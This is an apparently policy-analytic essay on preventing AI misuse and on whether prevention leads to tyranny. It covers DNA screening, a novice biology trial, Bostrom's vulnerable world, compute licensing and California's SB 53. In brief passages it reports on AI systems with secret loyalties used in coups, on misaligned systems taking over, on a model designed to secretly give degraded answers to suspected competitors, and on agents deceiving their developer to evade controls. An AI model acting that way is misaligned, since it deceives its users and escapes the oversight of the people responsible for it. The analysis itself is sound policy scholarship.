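Scattered training is therefore a much bigger threat to a cap of 10^24 FLOP than to control of the frontier. A thousand chips could fit into ten modest sites, but a hundred thousand would need a thousand such sites, and whoever ran them would have to escape the notice of chip sellers and electricity companies. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers have trouble keeping all their chips busy even inside one cluster.

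### The window prevention could buy

Without further prevention, the public gets a model about as capable as a given closed one roughly four to seven months later, or perhaps about a year later if private tests are more reliable. Defenders have about that much time under any policy that doesn't restrict open-weight releases.

A policy that stopped developers from publishing models with a particular dangerous capability could delay threat actors for longer, provided that nobody stole such a model, because they would have to train their own. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 to 16 each year, someone with a thousand chips would have to wait about 1.7 to 2.6 years after the capability first appeared at 10^26 FLOP, and someone with ten chips about 3.3 to 5.1 years. Compared with a wait of half a year, the policy would add one to two years for the actor with a thousand chips and three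 to four and a half for the actor with ten. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 each year, the added delay shrinks to about seven months and less than two years, respectively.

A state that can build a frontier cluster doesn't have to wait, so this kind of prevention can delay it only by restricting its access to chips. For everyone else, the wait lasts only as long as every developer with such a model keeps the weights private. A rule that binds American companies but not Moonshot or Z.ai would bring the wait back to about half a year, and it could end in a day if someone stole the weights and published them.

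## Tests of whether harm can be limited after release

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, its developer can't recall it, but others can still prepare for what its users might do. Hospitals can keep backup generators, for example, and companies that sell DNA can check who is buying it. Some researchers think such preparations deserve much more effort than they get, because controls on the models themselves will weaken as training gets cheaper.

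### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from a model to a disaster into five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a dangerous way, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Prevention acts on the first two stages. What Bernardi and colleagues call *adaptation* takes those two as given and acts on the other three. Society can *avoid* the dangerous use by making it harder or riskier to attempt, *defend* against it so that the attempt fails, or *remedy* the initial harm before it does more damage. (In climate policy, confusingly, "mitigation" means cutting emissions, which corresponds to prevention of dangerous AI.)

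One case is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack an electricity grid. States could try to prevent the attack by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and by getting better at detecting intruders before they strike. Grid operators could defend the grid by using AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and by warning each other about attacks. If the power still goes out, hospitals with backup generators can keep treating patients while engineers restart the grid, as they have practised.

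Several imperfect measures can together prevent most of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoidance stops 50 per cent of attempts, defence defeats 80 per cent of the rest, and remedies prevent 70 per cent of the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3 per cent of what it would have been without them. As with safeguards inside a model, this calculation underestimates the damage if the measures fail together. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work.

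Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one would work. To find out, they propose a repeating cycle of three steps: identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure their effect. Each new round starts from the risk that remains. This can be slow. People understood the harm from smoking for decades before governments did much to reduce it.

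### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, people can see what threat actors will soon be able to do and build defences against it.

Toner arrives at this idea by distinguishing two policy aims. One is to track or restrict the most advanced systems, which always need enormous computing clusters. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. The second aim gets harder every year because that capability keeps getting cheaper. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, controls on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable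 because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines a bomb needing less and less of it over time. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants and eventually anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore rejects the aim of permanently preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading, but she supports delaying their spread. Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping new capabilities private for longer, and researchers can make it start earlier by predicting a capability before it appears. Prediction may be the more useful method when open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. It also restricts nobody, although a false alarm would waste money on unneeded defences.

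She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

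Even after a capable model becomes public, an attacker may lack the practical skill to use its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an obstacle this is. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

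The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely,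 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, presumably because a video can show careful technique. The trial suggests that high scores on written tests, like those of the modified gpt-oss, can greatly overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

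However, the trial was too small given how few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent would complete the central tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The result is good evidence that these models didn't make most beginners competent, but it doesn't rule out that they roughly doubled the small number who succeed, which would matter if many people tried.

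The study also provides little evidence about later models. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. They could not study the subject between sessions, as a determined attacker would. On the other hand, the laboratory was fully equipped, the tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine them into a complete project. Even the nine who succeeded had not shown that they could make a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

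### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Almost anyone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check that the customer is legitimate. These checks work whichever AI model the attacker used, as would the secured DNA printers that Howard proposed.

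IFP is an American think tank that favours mandatory screening of DNA orders. Its guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) says that about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, roughly 70 per cent of them in China, the United States and the European Union. Many screen orders voluntarily, but not all do it well. IFP's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and the seller asked no questions. Critics dispute the methods of a 2025 study that found widespread screening failures, though IFP says unpublished tests support the study's general conclusion.

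AI can also help to disguise an order. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known dangerous proteins. They created over 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands got through. The researchers and the systems' makers then developed updates, and the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked as real proteins. Even so, this is a rare case in which people completed all three of Bernardi's steps, by finding a weakness, repairing it and measuring the result.

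Better screening tools help only at companies that use them. IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who looks for a seller, may be deterred, may get caught and may try again. In their model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 per cent had almost no benefit, because the attacker could still find one that didn't. The benefit rose quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of companies screened. IFP concludes that 70 to 80 per cent would reduce the risk meaningfully, provided that attackers can't tell which companies screen.

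IFP supports this with the history of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. But a car thief steals repeatedly and will probably take a protected car eventually, whereas a terrorist may need only one successful purchase. The 80 per cent target therefore depends mainly on the model's assumptions about attackers, whom nobody has been able to observe.

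The available estimates suggest that screening is worthwhile. IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without losing accuracy. It also cites British analyses that estimated a benefit of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. That ratio must depend on a guess about how many pandemics screening would prevent, since nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

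*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a shift from voluntary screening towards legal requirements in the United States, with similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy also requires benchtop DNA printers to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

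Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding are exempt, and an attacker could well be among them. The policy may still reach some of their suppliers. Hopkins expects access to the American market to encourage screening abroad, and IFP knows of a German company that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But certification has a drawback if IFP is right about uncertainty, because a public list of companies that screen also helps an attacker find those that don't.

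The government issued the policy 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027, more than two years after the deadline. That delay is several times longer than the usual lag between a closed model and an open equivalent.

### Software repair and other defences

Software companies can respond much faster. AI agents can find unknown flaws, so developers can repair them before attackers find them. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, an agent built for this purpose, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. The American research agency DARPA is also funding work to translate old programs from the language C into Rust, to eliminate a class of memory errors instead of repairing them one at a time.

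One foiled attack doesn't show what share of attacks such tools would stop. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. Until that is done, the fix itself can help an attacker, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

There is even less evidence about most other defences. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, but programs that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. Some defences, such as quarantines, backup power and stockpiles of medicine, have a long record against other dangers, but nobody knows how well they would work against attacks that AI made more frequent or sophisticated.

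Companies tend to spend too little on disease monitoring and safer public software because a company that pays for them bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded grants totaling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers other causes.

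### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A technology favours defence if it helps people prevent harm more than it helps others cause it. Whether AI favours defence probably varies by field.

In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same AI tools to look for flaws, and Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between them uncertain. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, but a defender can repair it for every user at once and may get the best models first. Early access should help a large software company more than a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff, so AI could make the best-defended organisations safer while leaving the worst-defended ones more exposed.

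Harm is harder to limit in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which concluded that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A new virus can spread by itself, while companies have to develop and test a vaccine, regulators have to approve it, and health workers have to deliver it to billions of people. The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccines was the fastest in history, yet IFP notes that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals, help because governments can prepare them before anyone knows what the next virus will be.

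Harm from deception is harder to judge. Cameras and editing programs can attach a record of where a picture came from, which helps honest people prove that it is genuine. But Bernardi and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a real recording as false because the public knows that convincing fakes exist, so forgeries can do damage even when nobody believes them. A country can at least rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

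The comparison changes when the attacker is a misaligned AI system acting on its own. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers and suggest removing the harmful ones from important positions, which is possible only if people still have the power to do so.

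### When preparation isn't enough

A defence that would otherwise work can fail if the harm spreads too quickly. If the number of people infected with a new virus doubled every five days and nothing slowed it down, one case would become about a million in 100 days. A vaccine that took a year would come too late to prevent most of the harm. Faster vaccine development would help, and so would slowing the spread in the meantime, for example with early detection and good masks.

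Irreversible harm cannot be remedied, and it undermines the three-step cycle, which relies on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. A bank can tighten its checks after a fraud and refund the victim, but no later improvement can undo a pandemic that has killed millions. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach runs into difficulty if a danger causes permanent damage before society can respond.

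When attacks are cheap, attackers can keep trying. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts will probably let through at least one of 100 independent attempts. That may be tolerable for phone scams, since each success does limited damage, but a single engineered pandemic could be disastrous. The ingredients for one have also become cheaper. IFP says the genetic material for a polio virus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today.

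The more of these features a harm has, the stronger the case for keeping the capability away from attackers. The extreme case is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which some technologies are so destructive and so easy to use that only far-reaching powers of prevention would be enough.

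## Arguments about whether prevention leads to tyranny

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could have removed those materials from circulation, and extortionists, fanatics or curious people would have destroyed many cities.

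He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

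Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough against such a technology. Bostrom thinks it plausible that threats of punishment can't deter everyone from mass destruction, and that more than one person in a million would remain undeterred. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of the attempts, 80 would succeed. States would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to intervene while an attacker was still preparing. If a single attack could kill billions, every state would have to do this, and Bostrom says even one state's refusal would be unacceptable, even if its constitution protected privacy. He therefore adds a second requirement, global governance strong enough to compel states.

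To show what such policing might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity, and officials review whatever it flags and can send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. People often misread this as a recommendation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He warns that despots could use surveillance to suppress rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance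 system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took it over. He suggests reducing that danger by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate. In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as tracking biological materials and checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff.

Much of the conclusion also follows from his definition of a black ball as a technology that vaccines, masks and restrictions on materials can't contain, which leaves only policing. To apply the argument to AI, someone has to show that AI, or something it helps people make, is that destructive and that easy to use. The trial with novices suggests that the models of mid-2025 hadn't made biological weapons anywhere near as easy to make as a bomb built from a battery and glass, though later models may do more. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is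 making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he also warns against relying too much on governance (*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, 2018).

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) doubts that governments are suited to preventing global catastrophes, because politicians care mostly about what happens within their borders and their terms of office. In reply to Bostrom, he argues that the power to prevent a disaster doesn't give rulers a reason to prevent it. For example, many governments could tax pollution but subsidise fuel instead. He adds that a world state would have to stay in power to prevent disasters, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that might strengthen its rivals, and develop dangerous weapons. Since governments have killed their own citizens in enormous numbers, he considers such a state a catastrophic risk. He would rather speed up decentralised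 research, because he expects dangerous inventions to have antidotes, just as viruses have vaccines.

The argument about incentives is a serious problem for Bostrom, who only sketches how to keep such a powerful government under control. The argument about antidotes is less convincing, because a virus can spread much faster than a vaccine can reach people. Faster research could produce both the virus and the vaccine sooner and still leave a deadly gap between them.

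### Licences and access to the full model

Howard thinks measures much milder than Bostrom's could lead to tyranny. If AI stops improving before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, he thinks licences for advanced models would do limited damage, mostly by protecting established companies. But people propose licences because they fear that AI will become the most powerful technology in history. In that case, Howard argues, licences would be dangerous because of who would hold the models.

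The public would get a restricted service, while staff at a few companies and some officials would have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its internal workings, change its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage would grow. If people also got most of their information through such models, whoever controlled the models could influence what everyone believed. The licensing board would decide who could build the technology, and Howard thinks this could make the board the most powerful group in the world. Ambitious people would try to join the board or the companies, and others would try to steal the weights. He fears that nobody could reverse this, because the surveillance needed to enforce the rules might also defeat a revolt.

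Howard is right that full access matters. A newspaper that relies on a restricted service can't easily discover whether the provider has told the model to play down a scandal. But he doesn't show that licensing would be the main cause of the imbalance. He himself points out that Google has unusually large amounts of data, makes its own AI chips and collects more data as people use its products. These advantages help concentrate power even without licensing.

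Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes the same trend in 2026. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities have almost no access to systems built on their own research. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who can do advanced work. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy under which a model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers objected.

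How much a licence would add to this depends on which models it covers. A company that already spends billions on a model can afford an application and some tests, and most of its potential rivals can't afford the training anyway. But a licence for models that are cheap to train would exclude people who could otherwise compete. Howard's argument is therefore much stronger against broad licensing than against rules for the few most expensive models.

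Publishing weights would also leave a large imbalance. Everyone would have the same file, but a company with 100,000 chips could run roughly a thousand times as many copies as a university with 100. Konwinski takes the risks of misuse seriously and doesn't want openness regardless of them. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons that would give independent scientists powerful models and the computers to study them. The commons could exist alongside licences. Somebody would still have to decide who could join, but more people outside the companies could check what the most powerful models do.

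### Why AI chips are harder to control than uranium

People who favour slowing AI down often compare a large risk of catastrophe with a short delay in getting AI's benefits. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj objects that this comparison leaves out how anyone would enforce the delay. Whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have enormous power, and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. The danger seems greater when many democracies are weakening.

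Supporters of strict controls reply that governments already restrict uranium without becoming tyrannies. thedavidsj, who had a leading role in advising the American government on export controls for AI chips, thinks the comparison fails. In large quantities, uranium that still contains its fissile part has two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but inspectors can ignore them once they know that the uranium is in a power station and not a bomb factory.

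A hospital, a film studio and someone developing a cyberweapon may all use the same kind of AI chip, so whether a use is dangerous depends on the calculation being run. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical method that would detect or block only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

That argument is not decisive, because regulators could start with the size of a calculation instead of judging every one. On the figures used earlier, doing 10^26 operations in a month takes about 100,000 chips. A regulator looking for training runs that large could inspect a small number of huge data centres and ignore everyone else. Similarly, an electricity company can tell that a building uses as much power as a factory without knowing what anyone does inside. The regulator would still have to distinguish training a new model from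 other heavy uses, such as answering customers' questions, and people disagree about whether inspectors could do that without seeing private data. But mostly large companies and governments would have to explain what they were doing.

A cap on compute has to keep falling as training gets more efficient, so within a few years regulators could be inspecting small businesses and university departments. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who wrote that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable.

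So the objection is weak against temporary controls on the largest data centres, but strong against trying to keep a fixed capability away from everyone indefinitely. thedavidsj accepts this difference of degree, and supports some export controls and rules requiring chip sellers to know their customers.

### Terms that a government could stretch

Even a narrow law can become dangerous if officials can decide what its words mean. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made this argument in March 2026, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he warned that a government could interpret terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" however it wants. Officials might call a model manipulative for criticising the president's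 tariffs, or a security threat for refusing to help with surveillance. They might call a model with its own moral sense an "autonomy risk" because it could disobey an illegal order.

He has a real example of a stretched term in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country, on the grounds that some of them might be useful. A secret court approved this, and the public learned of it only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

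Patel thinks AI makes such powers much more dangerous because it removes a practical limit on surveillance. Governments can already obtain far more data than their staff can examine. Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* gives the example of FinCEN, an American agency that fights financial crime. The agency receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them.

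For cameras, Patel makes a rough estimate of what it would cost to have AI examine the pictures:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cameras in the United States | 100 million |
| Pictures examined from each | one every 10 seconds |
| Tokens per picture | 1,000 |
| Price of an open model | 10 cents per million tokens |

Each camera would produce about 3.2 million pictures a year, or 3.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $315 to process. Processing the pictures from all the cameras would cost about $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. He assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, so the same job would cost $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

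The estimate covers only the processing. A government would also have to get access to millions of privately owned cameras, transmit and store the pictures, and act on the results. One picture every ten seconds would miss a lot. The system would also examine 864 billion pictures a day, so if it raised a false alarm for one in a million, police would receive 864,000 false alarms daily. That might make it useless for preventing crime, but a government that only wanted to follow a few thousand known opponents could use far fewer pictures and would get fewer false alarms. At Patel's price, a model could read a year of FinCEN reports for about $800, if they averaged 2,000 tokens each.

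A legislature can answer part of Patel's argument by defining its terms precisely. For example, a law could define a catastrophic risk by a minimum number of deaths and a short list of causes, which would exclude criticising tariffs. It could also let companies challenge a regulator in open court. The phone records case shows that precise wording isn't enough if officials can reinterpret it in secret, so making interpretations public matters as much as the definition.

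Patel's evidence also weakens his conclusion. The laws that the Pentagon used or threatened to use against Anthropic were not about AI safety, so a government can coerce AI companies even without AI safety laws. Patel replies that a law designed for AI would be an even better tool for coercion. He would ban particular harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, and restrict the government's own use of AI. But he admits that some regulation is probably unavoidable, that it could help companies coordinate on safety, and that he doesn't know how to design it so that nobody could abuse it.

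### How power could concentrate without safety rules

Tyranny could also arise without any safety rules. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently rely on other people. Generals need soldiers and presidents need civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far less cooperation. Forethought, the organisation behind the research, lists three dangers. AI workers could all be loyal to one leader. They could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, for instance if the head of a company arranged for military systems to obey him in a crisis. Or a few people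 could have exclusive access to the most dangerous AI abilities. The people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and Davidson and colleagues think one could happen even in an established democracy.

The AI systems in such a coup might be working exactly as their operators intended. Patel says successful alignment could look like this in the wrong hands, with millions of workers who never question an order. He contrasts them with the border guards who refused to shoot when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. He therefore wants AI systems to have a robust moral sense of their own, but recognises that somebody has to decide what it should be. A system that refused lawful orders because it misjudged a situation would be unintentionally misaligned, and possibly very dangerous.

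Making models widely available can prevent a monopoly on them, but it wouldn't solve this problem either, because it doesn't affect the government's monopoly on force. Patel concedes that open models would serve a surveillance state well. If every leading company refused to help, the government could wait a year or so and use an open model good enough to describe what a camera sees. He thinks AI lets everyone do more with what they already have, and a government already has police, prisons and an army.

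Some safety rules could make tyranny less likely. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most advanced ones among several parties. They want governments to increase oversight of frontier projects, set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. An inspector who tests models for dangerous hacking skills might also test them for secret loyalties. But inspectors who report only to a president offer little protection against that president, so legislators, courts or other independent bodies would have to see the results.

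Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in the discussion of Tabarrok's article. He would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, which would make a secret project to build extremely capable AI illegal and harder to hide. AI researcher Richard Ngo was more worried. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy people who consider catastrophe very likely had a significant chance of producing totalitarianism, or of putting governments in charge of alignment when companies would do it better. Both could be right, because a duty to publish information and a government monopoly on research would affect power in opposite ways.

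### Rules made before and after a disaster

Refusing to make rules now doesn't guarantee that there will be none later. In Bostrom's example of easily made bombs, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once several cities had been destroyed. He suggests that starting a careful surveillance project in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making it unnecessary to start a harsher one in a crisis.

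Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* applies this reasoning to much milder rules. It opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses, and is sceptical that AI will exterminate humanity, but it supports narrow rules against catastrophic misuse, partly because lawsuits can't deter damage on that scale. If someone used a company's model to cause $5 trillion of damage and the company was worth $800 billion, it couldn't pay for the other $4.2 trillion, so it has too little reason to prevent that part of the damage. This is also a problem for Howard's preference for liability, since an individual attacker could pay even less.

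The author's other reason is that national security officials will want to control frontier models once they understand what the models can do, and may try to keep them from the public altogether. The author would rather give the state a limited role first, with private institutions between it and the companies.

The claim that early rules would prevent harsher ones later is a prediction about politics, and early rules might have the opposite effect. A government that already had a register of every chip and a way to switch chips off remotely could expand its powers very quickly after a disaster. Published test results would be much less useful to a would-be dictator. People who want early rules as a way to avoid harsher ones should therefore prefer measures that are hard to repurpose.

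### Comparing the two risks

Someone who accepts that prevention could lower the risk of catastrophe and raise the risk of tyranny needs a way to compare them. Let *a* be the fall in the probability of catastrophe and *b* the rise in the probability of tyranny, over the same period. Let *k* be how bad tyranny is relative to catastrophe, so *k* = 1 means equally bad and *k* = 2 means twice as bad. If nothing else differs, the measure is worthwhile when

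*a* > *k* × *b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by 3. If tyranny is as bad as catastrophe, the measure is worthwhile, because 4 is more than 3. If tyranny is twice as bad, it isn't, because 4 is less than 6. The measure breaks even if tyranny is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, times as bad. Nobody has measured these changes in risk for any real policy, so the calculation can't settle the dispute, but it helps to identify where people disagree.

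People disagree strongly about *k*. thedavidsj thinks a permanent authoritarian future could be worse than no future because it could contain vast suffering, which implies a *k* above 1. One commenter on Tabarrok's article preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state and said that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another replied that people who push for extinction haven't experienced that either. Wei Dai, who had "arguably lived under totalitarianism", supported a pause in AI development, partly to allow more time to work out how to prevent AI from making totalitarianism more likely.

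The value of *k* also depends on which catastrophe and which tyranny people have in mind. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity could rebuild, so a permanent tyranny might well be worse. That comparison could change if the disaster were extinction, or if the dictatorship collapsed after 20 years. It would be misleading to use the probability of any serious AI disaster for *a* and then choose a *k* based on extinction.

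Measures can also be compared step by step. These numbers are invented too:

| Measure | Fall in catastrophe risk | Change in tyranny risk | Worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports on what models can do | 1 point | falls by 0.5 | *k* has any value |
| Licences and inspections for large data centres | 4 points | rises by 3 | *k* is below 1.33 |
| The same, plus monitoring of every chip | 6 points | rises by 8 | *k* is below 0.75 |

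At *k* = 0.7, the strictest package passes, because 6 is more than 5.6. But adding monitoring of every chip to licences and inspections lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 2 more points and raises the risk of tyranny by 5. That step fails on its own, because 2 is less than 3.5 (0.7 × 5). A government could therefore make a bad policy look worthwhile by combining it with a good one.

The two risks also affect each other. If a survivable disaster would lead to tyranny half the time, then a measure that lowers the chance of disaster by 4 points also lowers the chance of tyranny by 2. If the same measure directly adds 3 points to the chance of tyranny, it adds only 1 overall, and is worthwhile at any *k* below 4. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter said that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal and couldn't easily use people to keep it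 under control, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over. A measure that makes a coup more likely may therefore prevent less catastrophe than it seems to.

The formula also leaves out the benefits that prevention delays. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Tabarrok's article, noted that about 0.7 per cent of people die each year. If AI could have saved all of them, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 points to compensate. If the 4-point measure involved such a pause and the catastrophe was extinction, subtracting 0.7 from 4 would leave 3.3 points and lower the break-even value of *k* from 1.33 to 1.1. This probably overstates the number of lives a year's delay would lose, since even very capable AI would be unlikely to prevent every death in its first year.

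## What prevention laws and proposals require

The danger that prevention poses to liberty depends heavily on what it allows officials to do. The laws in force require a few large companies to publish documents and report accidents. The strictest proposal would have governments register almost every sizeable collection of AI chips in the world and ban some kinds of research.

### Laws that make companies disclose

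California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning they do themselves. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

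Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. They may not mislead people about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report such risks. But the law doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a model, and a company that writes a weak plan and follows it has largely complied.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Officials couldn't easily stretch this definition the way Patel fears.

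However, under this law's narrow definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since it injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage. The attack would still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to elicit it, though lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

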